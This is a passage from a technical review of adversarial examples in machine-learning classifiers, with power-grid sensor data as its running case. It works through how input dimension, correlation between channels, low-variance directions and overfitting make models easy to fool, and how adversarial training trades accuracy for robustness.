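Other researchers had already proved similar results for fully connected networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) had proved that adversarial examples exist for convolutional networks, but at a greater distance and without a way to find them. The distance in the new theorem is essentially the smallest possible, because even a random linear function needs a perturbation of that order. The theorem requires a fixed number of layers that do not widen much from one to the next, and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU.

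For standardised channels, a Euclidean step of length 1 is a change of about 0.12 standard deviations per channel on the 14-bus grid and 0.04 on the 118-bus grid. The actual step is some multiple of this, which the theorem does not specify. A random network's classifications are also arbitrary, so reversing one does not by itself amount to an error.

### What training changes

To test whether the square-root rule holds after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 pixels per edge to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. At each size, they trained convolutional networks with very similar structures and equal numbers of parameters. The sum of the absolute gradient entries still grew in proportion to √d, and attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.08 per cent of its range succeeded more often on the larger images. Accuracy on clean images was the same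 at every size.

Copying a pixel adds inputs but no information. A network could average the copies and be as robust as before, so the data cannot be the cause of the growth in vulnerability with image size. Networks trained in the ordinary way did not learn to do this, and were sensitive to differences between copies that never occur in the data. Adversarially trained networks came much closer. As Simon-Gabriel and colleagues strengthened the training attacks, vulnerability depended less on image size and finally not at all, and accuracy fell little until the dependence had almost disappeared. For any given accuracy, the adversarially trained networks were about equally vulnerable at all four sizes.

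Discarding seemingly redundant inputs can worsen the balance between accuracy and robustness in an adversarially trained network. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this with real 256-pixel photographs in 12 classes, which they shrank instead of enlarging. Under ordinary training, vulnerability again grew with image size. But adversarially trained networks achieved a better combination of accuracy and robustness on the original photographs than on the shrunken ones, presumably because the extra pixels in a real photograph contain information that copied pixels do not.

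### Independent channels and copies

A small calculation separates the number of channels from the way they are correlated. Suppose that a grid is either safe (y = +1) or unsafe (y = −1), and that each of d channels reads

zᵢ = a·y + noise,

where the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and is independent between channels. Each channel is then a separate piece of evidence of strength a. The best classifier adds up the channels and checks the sign. Dividing the sum by √d gives

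S = (z₁ + … + z_d)/√d = c·y + noise, with c = a√d,

where the noise again has a standard deviation of 1. Accuracy depends only on c, and for c = 3 it is 99.87 per cent.

An attacker who lowers every channel by ε lowers S by ε√d. On an average safe reading S equals c, so the attacker needs ε = c/√d to bring S to zero. For c = 3, the required ε is 1 with 9 channels and 0.1 with 900.

Now suppose all d channels are copies of one signal, 3y plus noise, and the model averages them. Accuracy is again 99.87 per cent. To bring the average down from 3 to zero, the attacker must lower every channel by 3, whether there are 9 channels or 900. The Euclidean size of each perturbation is √d times the change per channel.

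| Smallest perturbation that flips an average case | 9 channels | 900 channels |
|---|---|---|
| Independent channels, change per channel | 1 | 0.1 |
| Averaged copies, change per channel | 3 | 3 |
| Independent channels, Euclidean size | 3 | 3 |
| Averaged copies, Euclidean size | 9 | 90 |

The number of inputs alone does not determine how easily a model is fooled, because the effect of adding channels depends on how they are correlated and on the norm used to measure the perturbation. Adding independent channels makes the model easier to fool if the perturbation is measured by the change per channel, but makes no difference if it is measured by Euclidean size. Adding duplicate channels makes no difference by the first measure and makes the model harder to fool by the second.

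The table gives changes in units of the noise. The pattern is the same in standard-deviation units, which also include the spread between safe and unsafe readings. The changes per channel are then 0.71 and 0.10 for the independent channels and 0.95 for the copies.

A large number of inputs does not by itself make a model easier to fool, even when the channels are independent. The comparison held accuracy fixed, so each of the 900 channels carried only a tenth as much evidence as each of the 9. If every channel instead has strength 0.1, going from 9 channels to 900 raises accuracy from 62 to 99.87 per cent, and flipping an average case still takes a change of 0.1 per channel. The model is vulnerable because it relies on weak evidence, which having many channels makes usable. No defence can help here without other information, because an attacker who moves every reading by 0.1 towards zero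 makes safe and unsafe grids look exactly alike.

Real measurements lie between these extremes. If d channels consist of k independent groups of copies, the change per channel is c/√k, which depends on the number of independent groups rather than the number of sensors. With c = 3, the change would be 0.35 if all 72 measurements of the 14-bus grid were independent and 0.58 if they formed 27 groups, one for each state variable. It would be 1.3 if they formed only five groups, the number of components that accounted for nearly all the variance in Hoque and colleagues' simulation. Actual channels do not divide into exact groups of copies, but redundancy should help a model that uses it well.

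A model with many correlated inputs does not necessarily use them well. For example, if a model receives two copies of the same measurement, weights of 10 and −9 give the same output as averaging whenever the copies agree. But an attacker can then shift the output by 3 by changing each copy by only 3/19, or about 0.16, in opposite directions. With averaging, the attacker would have to change both copies by 3.

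Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, found the same dependence on correlation and norm in models that estimate a quantity. They showed that the worst squared error within a budget ε is

(|error without attack| + ε‖w‖)²,

where ‖w‖ is the sum of the absolute weights for a largest-change budget and the Euclidean length of the weights for a Euclidean one. In one of their examples, the ordinary error falls to zero as weak channels are added, while the error under a largest-change attack grows without limit. The example depends on its units, however. The channels' values shrink as 1/√d while the budget stays fixed, so the attack becomes ever larger relative to normal variation. If the budget is instead a fixed number of standard-deviation units, the attacker's effect on the estimate does not grow at all.

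Their other example is closer to a power grid, because a smaller set of hidden variables drives many correlated channels. Ribeiro and Schön fitted it with the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest Euclidean length of any weights that fit the training data exactly. Adding channels made this model more robust to Euclidean attacks but less robust to largest-change attacks. The Euclidean length of the weights fell with more channels, but the sum of their absolute values did not. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) attributes such vulnerability to a mismatch between the norm that the fit minimises and the norm that limits the attacker. When these norms are mismatched, its bound on the damage grows as the square root of the number of channels.

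Experiments that simply add inputs are hard to interpret. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) tests networks that detect intrusions from features of computer traffic. As the number of features rose from 12 to 123, the attacks' success rate dipped and then climbed steeply. The paper attributes the climb to attackers being able to spread subtle changes over many less important features. But the added features also differ from the first 12 in how informative they are and how they correlate, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of their number.

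### Concentration of measure

Another argument that dimension matters concerns the input space and applies to every classifier. In many high-dimensional spaces, nearly every point is close to any given region that fills half the space, a property called concentration of measure. On a sphere of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions, at least 99.6 per cent of the surface lies within 0.1 of any region that covers half of it. In 72 dimensions, the guaranteed share is only 56 per cent.

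Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, applied this to classifiers, which divide the input space into one region per class. At least one region fills no more than half the space. The other regions together fill at least half, so nearly every point in that one region is close to a point the classifier assigns to another class.

Suppose that every input lies between 0 and 1, so that the input space is a cube. Shafahi and colleagues proved that a random member of such a class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance ε, with probability at least

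1 − U exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The exponent here corrects a misprint that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found in the published theorem. U is the class's highest probability density, scaled so that data spread evenly over the whole cube have a density of 1. For small colour images with 3,072 inputs, changing each input by 0.05 gives ε = 2.8. If U were close to 1, adversarial examples of this size would be practically certain for any classifier.

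Correlated data have a much larger U. If a class occupies only a fraction V of the cube, its density must reach at least 1/V somewhere. Suppose that 27 of a grid's 72 channels vary freely and that, given their values, physics and noise confine each of the other 45 to a band of 1 per cent of its range. The data then occupy 0.01⁴⁵ = 10⁻⁹⁰ of the cube, so U is at least 10⁹⁰. The bound rises above zero only when ε exceeds about 8. Opposite corners of the cube are only 8.5 apart, so the theorem guarantees nothing about small perturbations. Without noise, the data would lie exactly on the manifold, which has zero volume, and their density would be infinite.

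The theorem is also weak for budgets that limit the largest change to any one input, which are common for sensors. On the cube, its guarantee for a largest change of ε is no better than for a Euclidean change of ε. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives a negative number even if the data are spread evenly. Shafahi and colleagues showed that some regions of the cube do expand that slowly, so the weakness is not only due to a loose proof.

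They also studied the effect of dimension by replacing each pixel of the MNIST digits with a b × b block of copies. They proved that the Euclidean perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier grows by exactly a factor of b, so the change per pixel stays the same, as in the averaged-copies case above. Ordinary classifiers nevertheless became easier to fool as the images grew. Adversarially trained ones tolerated about twice the Euclidean perturbation each time the edge length doubled, consistent with the theorem.

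Enlarged digits with 3,136 inputs were also far harder to attack than CIFAR-10 photographs with 3,072. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the distribution of the data matters more than its dimension. Photographs are harder to classify than digits for other reasons too, so this comparison is weaker evidence for their conclusion than the theorem about copies.

A large U makes the bound uninformative, but does not show that a robust classifier exists. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved that if some classifier is robust to Euclidean perturbations of size ε, at least one class must have nearly all its probability in a region whose volume is at most a constant times exp(−dε). This condition is not sufficient, because two classes could occupy the same tiny region. A robust classifier does exist if the regions of different classes are also mostly at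 least 2ε apart, although the proof does not provide a general way to train one.

Correlated measurements easily satisfy the small-volume requirement. They less clearly satisfy the separation requirement, because the safe and unsafe operating points of a grid meet at a limit.

### The same images at several resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested both the assumption and the prediction. They used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated images that a classifier had to attribute to one of ten generators. They shrank each image to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per edge, so that the subject stayed the same while the number of inputs changed. They trained four architectures on each dataset at each size, once without a defence and once with each of three defences, for a total of 192 networks.

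To measure localisation, they enclosed all the images of a class in a box aligned with the principal components of the class, and calculated

λ = −ln(volume of the box)/d.

A larger λ means the class fills a smaller share of the space, even after allowing for the number of dimensions. For the seed photographs, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels per edge to 2.91 at 96. It also rose from 0.82 to 2.27 for the food dataset and from 1.28 to 2.70 for the generated images. The 72-channel grid described above would have a λ of about 2.9.

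These values are approximate. The calculation needs at least as many images as inputs, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues rotated, cropped and filtered a few hundred photographs to make 30,000, which probably vary less than 30,000 new photographs would. But the values would have to be wrong by several orders of magnitude for Shafahi's bound to explain actual attacks. At λ = 0.80, the bound guarantees adversarial examples only for typical changes of more than half the pixel range, while actual attacks needed changes of about a hundredth of the range or less.

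The theory does not predict whether larger images are easier to attack, but in experiments they were. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues took the most robust network at each resolution and found the mean squared change per input that was enough to fool it on 90 per cent of the images it had classified correctly. As resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels per edge, this change fell by a factor of about 6 for food, 15 for seeds and more than 20 for generated images.

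The typical change per input, which is the square root of this quantity, fell by factors of about 2.4 to 4.8 as the number of inputs rose 39-fold. It would have fallen by a factor of √39, or about 6.2, if the inputs had been independent channels of ever weaker evidence, and not at all if they had been averaged copies. All three datasets lie between these two cases. The total Euclidean size of the perturbation grew by factors of 1.3 to 2.7, so by that measure the larger images were harder to attack.

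The decline was steepest for the generated images, where a classifier has to rely on faint traces of the generator. This fits the idea that the vulnerability comes from relying on many weak pieces of evidence. Results from one architecture also cast doubt on the number of inputs as the sole cause. It resized every image to 224 × 224 pixels, so the network itself always had the same number of inputs, but without a defence, the mean squared change needed on the seed photographs still fell tenfold. The finer detail in the images, or the number of pixels available to the attacker, must have contributed.

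Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also considered attackers who want a particular wrong answer, such as "safe" for a grid in any other condition. They proved that the extra change needed to produce a chosen answer becomes negligible as the dimension grows, but the proof assumes that the density stays bounded, which is not true of their own data. In the experiments on seeds, producing a chosen wrong answer took 3.8 times the mean squared change needed for an arbitrary wrong answer at the lowest resolution and 2.25 times at the highest.

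### Stability to noise without stability to attack

A large number of inputs does have one reliable effect, which is to hide adversarial vulnerability from tests with random noise. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, calculated how well it is hidden. Suppose that the decision boundary is flat and lies at distance r from an input, and that a tester draws random perturbations from a ball of radius R around the input. The chance that one of them crosses the boundary is at most

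½(1 − r²/R²)^(d/2).

With 72 channels, a random noise trial has at most about an 11 per cent chance of revealing the weakness if the noise is no more than five times the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. The true chance is about 4 per cent, so a hundred trials would almost certainly reveal it. With 700 channels, the chance per trial is less than one in three million, which makes noise testing practically useless.

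Sutton and colleagues compared adversarial attacks with random noise on several sets of images. In a typical task with two CIFAR-10 classes, a gradient-based attack succeeded on about 90 per cent of the test images. They tried 2,000 random perturbations, up to five times as large as the successful attack, on each vulnerable image. Only 2.6 per cent of these images were misclassified even once. With perturbations up to ten times as large, the figure was 41 per cent. For two standard networks trained on ImageNet, whose images have about 150,000 inputs, the figure was below 3 per cent even with perturbations ten times as large.

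The flat-boundary formula predicts far fewer failures on CIFAR-10 than this. It predicts that, at ten times the size, fewer than one vulnerable image in a thousand would fail in 2,000 trials. Either the boundaries curve towards the images or the attack often missed the smallest perturbation, and both explanations make the formula unreliable for calculating a failure rate.

Sutton and colleagues also used a simple model to show how high accuracy can coexist with vulnerability. Points of two classes fill two overlapping balls of radius 1, and a flat boundary lies halfway between the centres. In high dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies close to any plane through its centre. A typical point is therefore about as far from the boundary as the centre of its ball, and very few points are on the wrong side. For 99.9 per cent accuracy, the centres must be about 0.35 from the boundary in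 72 dimensions, but only 0.03 in 10,000. The classifier in 10,000 dimensions is just as accurate and much easier to attack. It again combines many weak and nearly independent pieces of evidence, so the model describes correlated sensors no better than Shafahi's bound does.

Random noise fails to reveal the weakness only if there is a gap between typical points and the boundary. Sutton and colleagues replaced the two balls with half-balls that touch along their flat faces, which leaves no gap. Random noise then caused misclassifications at a rate that did not fall to zero however many dimensions they added. Similarly, ordinary sensor noise may be enough to reveal that classification is fragile at an operating point very close to a grid's safety limit.

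## How correlation between channels creates sensitive directions

Large opposite weights on two copies of one measurement make a model more fragile without making it more accurate. But when two channels are strongly correlated rather than identical, and the small difference between them helps to separate the classes, the most accurate model needs such weights to magnify that difference. An attacker can then imitate the difference with a very small change to the inputs. Training on limited data can produce the same weights when the difference is only noise. The model's gradient looks much the same in both cases, but the sensitivity improves accuracy only in the first.

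### Dividing by the variance

Suppose that readings from safe and unsafe grids follow two Gaussian distributions with means m₊ and m₋ and the same covariance matrix C, and that the two classes are equally common. The logarithm of the probability density of a reading z in the safe class is

−½(z − m₊)ᵀC⁻¹(z − m₊) + constant,

and the unsafe class has the same expression with m₋. The most accurate classifier picks the class with the higher density. When we subtract one expression from the other, the terms that are quadratic in z cancel, which leaves the linear function

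F(z) = ΔᵀC⁻¹(z − z̄), with Δ = m₊ − m₋,

where z̄ is the midpoint between the two means. No other classifier, however complicated, makes fewer errors on such data. Its weights are w = C⁻¹Δ, the inverse covariance times the difference between the class means.

The principal components of C are uncorrelated, so in these coordinates C⁻¹ just divides each component by its variance. If the class means differ by Δₖ along component k, and the variance there is vₖ, the weight is

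wₖ = Δₖ/vₖ.

Halving the variance of a component doubles its weight, because a given gap between the means is better evidence when the readings scatter less around them. The error rate is Φ(−D/2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and

D² = Δ₁²/v₁ + Δ₂²/v₂ + …

D is the Mahalanobis distance between the class means, which measures their separation relative to the spread of the data in each direction. A low-variance component can add as much to D² as a high-variance one, even though the means are much closer together along the low-variance component. An attacker whose perturbations are limited in Euclidean size can therefore cover the distance between the means along that component with a much smaller change to the input.

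C describes the variation within one class. The covariance of all the training data also includes the gap between the classes, but using it instead changes the length of w but not its direction. Similarly, in linear regression, the best weights for estimating a quantity are the inverse covariance of the channels times the covariance of each channel with that quantity.

### Two sensors with a correlation of 0.99

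Take two sensors whose readings have a variance of 1 within each class and a correlation of 0.99. The principal components are the sum and the difference of the readings, both divided by √2. The sum has a variance of 1.99 and the difference has a variance of 0.01. Let the class means differ by 2 along the sum and by 0.2 along the difference. The weights are then

2/1.99 ≈ 1 for the sum and 0.2/0.01 = 20 for the difference.

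The gap between the classes is ten times smaller along the difference than along the sum, but the weight is twenty times larger. The difference is the better evidence because it contributes 4 to D², while the sum contributes 2. The classifier errs about 11 per cent of the time. Each class mean lies 0.15 from the boundary, a distance equal to D²/(2‖w‖), where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector.

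The nearest-centroid classifier picks the class whose mean is closer, so its weights are Δ. It misclassifies about 24 per cent of readings, and its boundary is 1.0 away from each mean. The accurate classifier makes less than half as many errors, but an attacker can fool it on an average reading with less than a sixth of the perturbation.

The accurate classifier gives the first sensor a weight of 14.9 and the second a weight of −13.4. To flip an average safe reading, an attacker lowers the first sensor and raises the second by about 0.11 each. A drift of 0.2 in the first sensor alone would have the same effect, so fault tests like those of Windmann and colleagues, which use drifts of up to 0.75 standard deviations, would reveal this model's vulnerability.

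A low-variance direction can carry information about the class without any unusual coincidence. Suppose that a change of class shifts the first sensor by 0.2 and leaves the second alone. A classifier that reads only the first sensor errs 46 per cent of the time, and one that reads only the second can do no better than guess. With both, the error falls to 24 per cent, because subtracting the second reading removes most of the variation that the sensors share. The weights are about 10 and −10, and the boundary is 0.07 from each class mean. In a power grid, for example, voltage angles at neighbouring buses tend to rise and fall together, but the flow on the line between them depends on the difference between those angles.

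What happens as the correlation approaches 1 depends on whether the gap between the classes shrinks along with the spread:

| Correlation | Gap fixed at 0.2: error | Gap fixed at 0.2: distance to boundary | Gap fixed at 2 standard deviations: error | Gap fixed at 2 standard deviations: distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 21% | 0.55 | 11% | 0.48 |
| 0.99 | 11% | 0.15 | 11% | 0.15 |
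| 0.999 | 0.06% | 0.11 | 11% | 0.047 |
| 0.9999 | practically 0 | 0.10 | 11% | 0.015 |

If the gap along the difference stays at 0.2 as the correlation rises, the classifier becomes almost perfect and the distance levels off at 0.1, half the gap. More precise instruments would have this effect, since they reduce the disagreement between sensors without changing the physical gap between the classes. If the gap stays at two standard deviations, the accuracy doesn't change, and the distance shrinks towards zero in proportion to the square root of 1 minus the correlation. This can happen when an engineer moves two sensors closer together, which reduces both their normal disagreement and the part of it that depends on the class. In every row, the nearest-centroid classifier is wrong 21 to 24 per cent of the time and its boundary stays about 1.0 away.

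The problems in the two right-hand columns are equally easy without an attacker but differ greatly in difficulty under attack. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) proves that this can happen even when the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variances. Because D cannot measure difficulty under attack, the paper introduces an adversarial signal-to-noise ratio that does.

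### What robustness costs

For a Euclidean budget ε, the classifier with the lowest possible error under attack is also linear. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives its weights as

w = (C + τI)⁻¹Δ, or Δₖ/(vₖ + τ) for component k,

a form that earlier researchers had already derived in closely related settings. I is the identity matrix. The number τ is zero without an attacker and grows with the budget. It solves the equation τ‖w‖/2 = ε.

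Adding τ to every variance hardly affects a component with a large variance, but can greatly reduce the weight of one with a small variance. In the two-sensor example, a budget of 0.05 gives a τ of about 0.01. This doubles the difference's variance in the formula, which halves its weight from 20 to 10. A budget of 0.1 gives a τ of about 0.09 and reduces the weight to 2. As τ becomes very large, the weights become proportional to Δ and the classifier becomes the nearest-centroid classifier.

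| Classifier | Weights on sum and difference | Distance from class mean to boundary | Error without attack | Error at a budget of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 1.0 and 20 | 0.15 | 11% | 34% |
| Most robust at this budget | 0.96 and 2.0 | 0.53 | 20% | 25% |
| Nearest centroid | 2.0 and 0.2 | 1.0 | 24% | 26% |

Accuracy and robustness do not conflict if the whole class difference lies along components with the same variance, because adding τ then changes all the relevant weights by the same factor. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) considers a difference that lies entirely along the components with the smallest variance, and finds that the best robust classifier is again linear. Low variance alone is therefore not a weakness. In *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, Mouton (2024) describes two classes that differ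 by 2 in one feature, while every other feature has a standard deviation of 10. A classifier that uses only the first feature makes no errors, and its boundary is a comfortable distance of 1 from every input.

The conflict begins when the class difference lies along components with different variances. Kumano proved this for linear transformers, which infer a classifier from labelled examples in their input. After ordinary training, even with unlimited data, these models fall short of the best possible robustness whenever the difference involves at least two distinct variances. Kumano also trained ordinary six-layer transformers on photographs from Caltech-256. Adversarial training raised their accuracy under attack from 23.8 to 62.4 per cent but lowered their clean accuracy from 78.0 to 74.6 per cent. This is the same trade-off, but because the photographs are not Gaussian, the result does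 not confirm that low-variance components caused it.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, interpret the vulnerability as a mismatch between two measures of distance. The classifier's output depends on Mahalanobis distance, but the attacker is limited in Euclidean distance. In their Gaussian model, for a fixed total variance, an attack does the least damage when every direction has the same variance. Correlated channels have very unequal variances across directions, even after standardising.

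Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out how much usefulness a single direction keeps under attack. For a principal component with overall standard deviation σ, it is

(correlation with the label) − ε/σ.

In the two-sensor example, the difference has a correlation of 0.71 with the label and an overall standard deviation of 0.14, including the gap between classes. A budget of 0.1 removes all of its usefulness. The sum has a lower initial correlation, 0.58, but keeps 0.52 at the same budget.

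Goh applied the formula to photographs of trucks and frogs and found no single component that was both very useful and very fragile. The low-variance components were fragile, but each was nearly useless by itself. Adding many of them, each with the sign that matched the label, produced a feature that was both useful and fragile. Examining components one at a time can therefore miss this vulnerability.

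### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, described the geometry of this weakness and offered it as a replacement for the linear explanation. They pointed out that when an image has more pixels, a linear model responds more strongly to a perturbation but also to the image itself, so the ratio between the two responses need not change. They enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels per edge and trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for a boundary with a wide gap on either side, at each size. Both SVMs misclassified 2.7 per cent of the test digits, and a perturbation of about 0.16 per pixel was enough to fool either one on 99 per cent.

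They also built a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier, an SVM, learned to ignore the left half. Moving an image to the decision boundary turned its right half grey, which a person would also place between the two classes. This shows that linearity does not always cause adversarial examples. The result is consistent with the weaker claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that a linear model can have them if it has enough inputs.

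Tanay and Griffin instead attribute the weakness to the deviation angle, which is the angle θ between a classifier's weights and those of the nearest-centroid classifier. If the boundary passes through the midpoint between the class means, each mean is at a distance of

½‖Δ‖ cos θ

from it. The nearest-centroid classifier has an angle of 0°, which gives the largest possible distance. The accurate classifier for the two sensors has an angle of 81°, and since cos 81° is about 0.15, the distance shrinks from 1.0 to 0.15.

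Their measure of adversarial strength makes the angle easier to interpret. Reflect the mean of one class in the boundary, as in a mirror. The reflection is the nearest point that the classifier assigns to the other class with equal confidence. If it coincides with the other class's mean, the attacker has had to produce a typical member of that class, and the strength is zero. If it is almost on top of the original mean, the strength approaches its maximum of 90°. In general, the strength is

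arctan(distance from the reflection to the other class's mean / distance from the reflection to the original mean),

which equals the deviation angle when the boundary passes through the midpoint.

A classifier can have a large deviation angle without gaining any accuracy. Suppose we add a large weight along a direction in which the data do not vary. The extra term is the same for every reading, so if we adjust the constant to cancel it, no classification changes. But the boundary tilts until it lies almost flat against the data. If the data vary slightly in that direction, a few classifications change. Tanay and Griffin calculated an example with a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° along the low-variance direction changes only 0.2 per cent of the classifications, but brings the boundary more than six times closer to the data.

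A sensitive direction exists whenever one channel nearly duplicates another. For any accurate classifier of such data, there is another that is far easier to attack but almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, so test accuracy can't be used to tell them apart.

### Large weights from fitted noise

A training algorithm has no obvious reason to tilt a boundary for nothing, but limited data can make it do so. Suppose that the difference between two sensors contains no information about the class, and that an engineer has n training readings, half from each class. By chance, the average difference will not be quite the same in both classes. If its variance is v, the gap is typically about 2√(v/n). Dividing by the variance turns it into a weight of

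2/√(nv).

With 100 readings and a correlation of 0.9999, v is 0.0001, the spurious weight is about 20 and the weight on the sum is about 1. These are the same weights as in the useful case above. If the class means are again 2 apart along the sum, the boundary is only about 0.05 from each mean. The spurious term increases the variance of the classifier's output by 4/n, or 0.04, from about 2, so the error rate rises only from 24.0 to 24.2 per cent. As v shrinks, the sensitivity grows without limit, but the loss of accuracy stays the same.

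Errors in the estimated variances increase this sensitivity. With 72 independent channels of equal variance and 100 readings, the smallest eigenvalue of the estimated covariance matrix is typically about 2 per cent of the true variance. Inverting the matrix then makes any weight along the corresponding eigenvector more than 40 times too large.

Tanay and Griffin produced the same effect with the black and white images. They replaced 5 per cent of them with pure noise, so no classifier could have an error rate below 2.5 per cent. An SVM with regularisation, which penalises large weights, had a deviation angle of about 3°. Without regularisation, the SVM classified every training image correctly, including the noise images, and its deviation angle rose to 87°. The perturbations that fooled it were barely visible and looked like random noise, similar to those that fool deep networks.

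Tanay and Griffin trained classifiers on the 3s and 7s at seven levels of regularisation. The deviation angle rose steadily from about 4° at the strongest level to 83° at the weakest. Test error was lowest in the middle of the range, and weakening the regularisation further increased both the error and the angle. They therefore distinguish two kinds of adversarial examples. Those that affect classifiers with angles up to that of the most accurate one result from a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, while those that affect classifiers with larger angles come from overfitting.

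They also measured how each classifier distributed its weights over the principal components. At the best level of regularisation, components with more variance had larger weights, roughly in proportion to their standard deviations. Low-variance components began to dominate only when the classifier overfitted. For these digits, most of the useful class difference apparently lies along high-variance components. Dividing the class difference along a component by a small variance gives a large weight only if the difference does not shrink even faster than the variance.

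Regularisation protects a model only in the units in which it is applied. Tanay and Griffin standardised each pixel before training, as engineers routinely do with sensor channels. The test error fell to 1.2 per cent, but the deviation angle was about 86°, with large weights on pixels at the edge of the image that almost never change. After whitening, which divides every principal component by its standard deviation, the error was 1.5 per cent and the angle was practically 90°. Rounding errors had left a trace of variance in components that should have had none, and whitening magnified it. Perturbations with a length of about 10⁻¹⁸ were enough to fool this classifier, so any disturbance could change its answer. The same could happen with a sensor channel that hardly changed during the training period. Setting a minimum for the variance used in rescaling would prevent this.

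### Telling useful sensitivity from fitted noise

The simplest way to check whether the suspect weights reflect signal or fitted noise is to weaken them and measure the error on new data. In the example with a correlation of 0.99, removing the weight on the difference between the channels raises the error from 11 to 24 per cent. When the same weight comes from fitted noise, removing it slightly lowers the error. Removing low-variance components can also serve as a defence, but here it is used only for diagnosis.

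A second check is to train two models on separate halves of the data. Useful weights should be similar in both models and change little as the data grow. Spurious weights have random signs, so their signs often differ between the models, and they shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The two halves should come from different operating periods, because a fault that lasts for the whole recording would give both models the same spurious weight.

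The weights of deep networks do not separate so neatly. Tanay and Griffin suspected that the adversarial examples of deep networks came from overfitting. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the sensitive directions contain real information instead. They slightly perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then changed its label to that class. Nearly every label in the new training set looked wrong to a person. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered ones. When they had chosen the new classes at random, the new network classified 63.3 per cent of the test images correctly. Guessing would score 10 per cent, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real images.

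Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that the perturbations also carry faint traces of robust features, which could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88 per cent accuracy in the version with random labels. This explanation applies less to a second version of the experiment. There, Ilyas and colleagues relabelled every image in a class as the same other class, so the robust features in an image pointed to the wrong answer on the test set. The new network still classified 43.7 per cent of the test images correctly.

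Not every adversarial example works this way. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that fooled one network but did not transfer to others and were not useful for training a new one. The same image can evidently have both kinds of adversarial example. If perturbations that fool a sensor model don't transfer to a model trained on different data and don't help train a new one, fitted noise is the more likely cause.

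Goh also points out that a mixture of a robust, useful direction and a fragile, useless one looks both useful and fragile, because it is correlated with the label and a small perturbation can reverse it. A tilted boundary is such a mixture. The relabelling experiment can distinguish a mixture from a single direction that is both useful and fragile. An attack on a mixture would mostly alter the useless part, so a network trained on the result would not learn to classify real images.

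### Attacks that leave the true answer unchanged

Some perturbations that change a model's answer also change the correct one. In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) distinguish these from failures of the model. In their setting, a true set of weights w* determines the label of every input. They call an attack consistent if it changes the model's decision without changing the true score. Such an attack can still be physically inconsistent, meaning that it violates the relations between channels.

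An attack leaves the true score unchanged if it is perpendicular to w*, so it can exploit only the part of the model's weights that is also perpendicular to w*. Call this part w⊥. An attack with Euclidean budget ε exists for an input z exactly when

ε‖w⊥‖ ≥ |w · z|.

The left side is the largest change that the attacker can make in the model's output, and the right side is the size of the output itself. For Gaussian inputs with mean zero and covariance C, the share of inputs with such an attack is

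2Φ(ε‖w⊥‖/√(wᵀCw)) − 1.

The denominator is the typical size of the model's output. A misplaced weight does more harm in a low-variance direction because an attacker can exploit it just as much there, but it adds less to the output on normal data.

Vilucchio and colleagues examined covariances whose variances fall as a power of their rank, a simple model of strongly correlated data. The true weights lay along the first principal component. Two models were equally well aligned with these weights, but the first had its misplaced weights on the next ten components and the second had them on later components with even lower variances. The second model was more vulnerable. With 100 channels, variances proportional to 1/rank, a correlation of 0.5 between the model's weights and the true ones, and perturbations of up to a tenth of a standard deviation per channel, their formula predicts that attacks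 succeed on 24 per cent of inputs for the first model and 30 per cent for the second. The difference is modest because the first component accounts for most of the output in both models. Both became harder to attack when the variances fell more steeply, because the data then varied more along the true direction.

More data helps but does not remove the problem. Under the paper's assumptions, even the best possible estimate of w* misplaces some weight for any finite ratio of training examples to channels. In the theory, the model's errors therefore come from imperfect estimation, as with the spurious weights above. The theory does not cover cases where the true rule itself depends on a low-variance direction.

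A second part of the theory is closer to instrument data, with a few hidden variables producing many measurements through a fixed matrix, plus noise (z = Hx + e). The attacker changes the hidden variables, so every perturbation is physically consistent. This attacker cannot exploit weights along off-manifold directions, which only add noise to the output, but an attacker who can falsify individual channels can. Over the range that Vilucchio and colleagues plotted, measuring more features reduced the total error under physically consistent attack but increased the share of correct answers that an attack could overturn. Both trends reversed when the number of features became extremely large.

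### Which components attacks use

Measurements are needed to show whether attacks on trained networks use low-variance directions. Hendrycks and Gimpel found in 2017 that adversarial images vary more than clean ones along the later principal components, according to *Implicit Generative Modeling of Random Noise during Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2018). Mouton examined the perturbations themselves in three networks for each of four small-image tasks.

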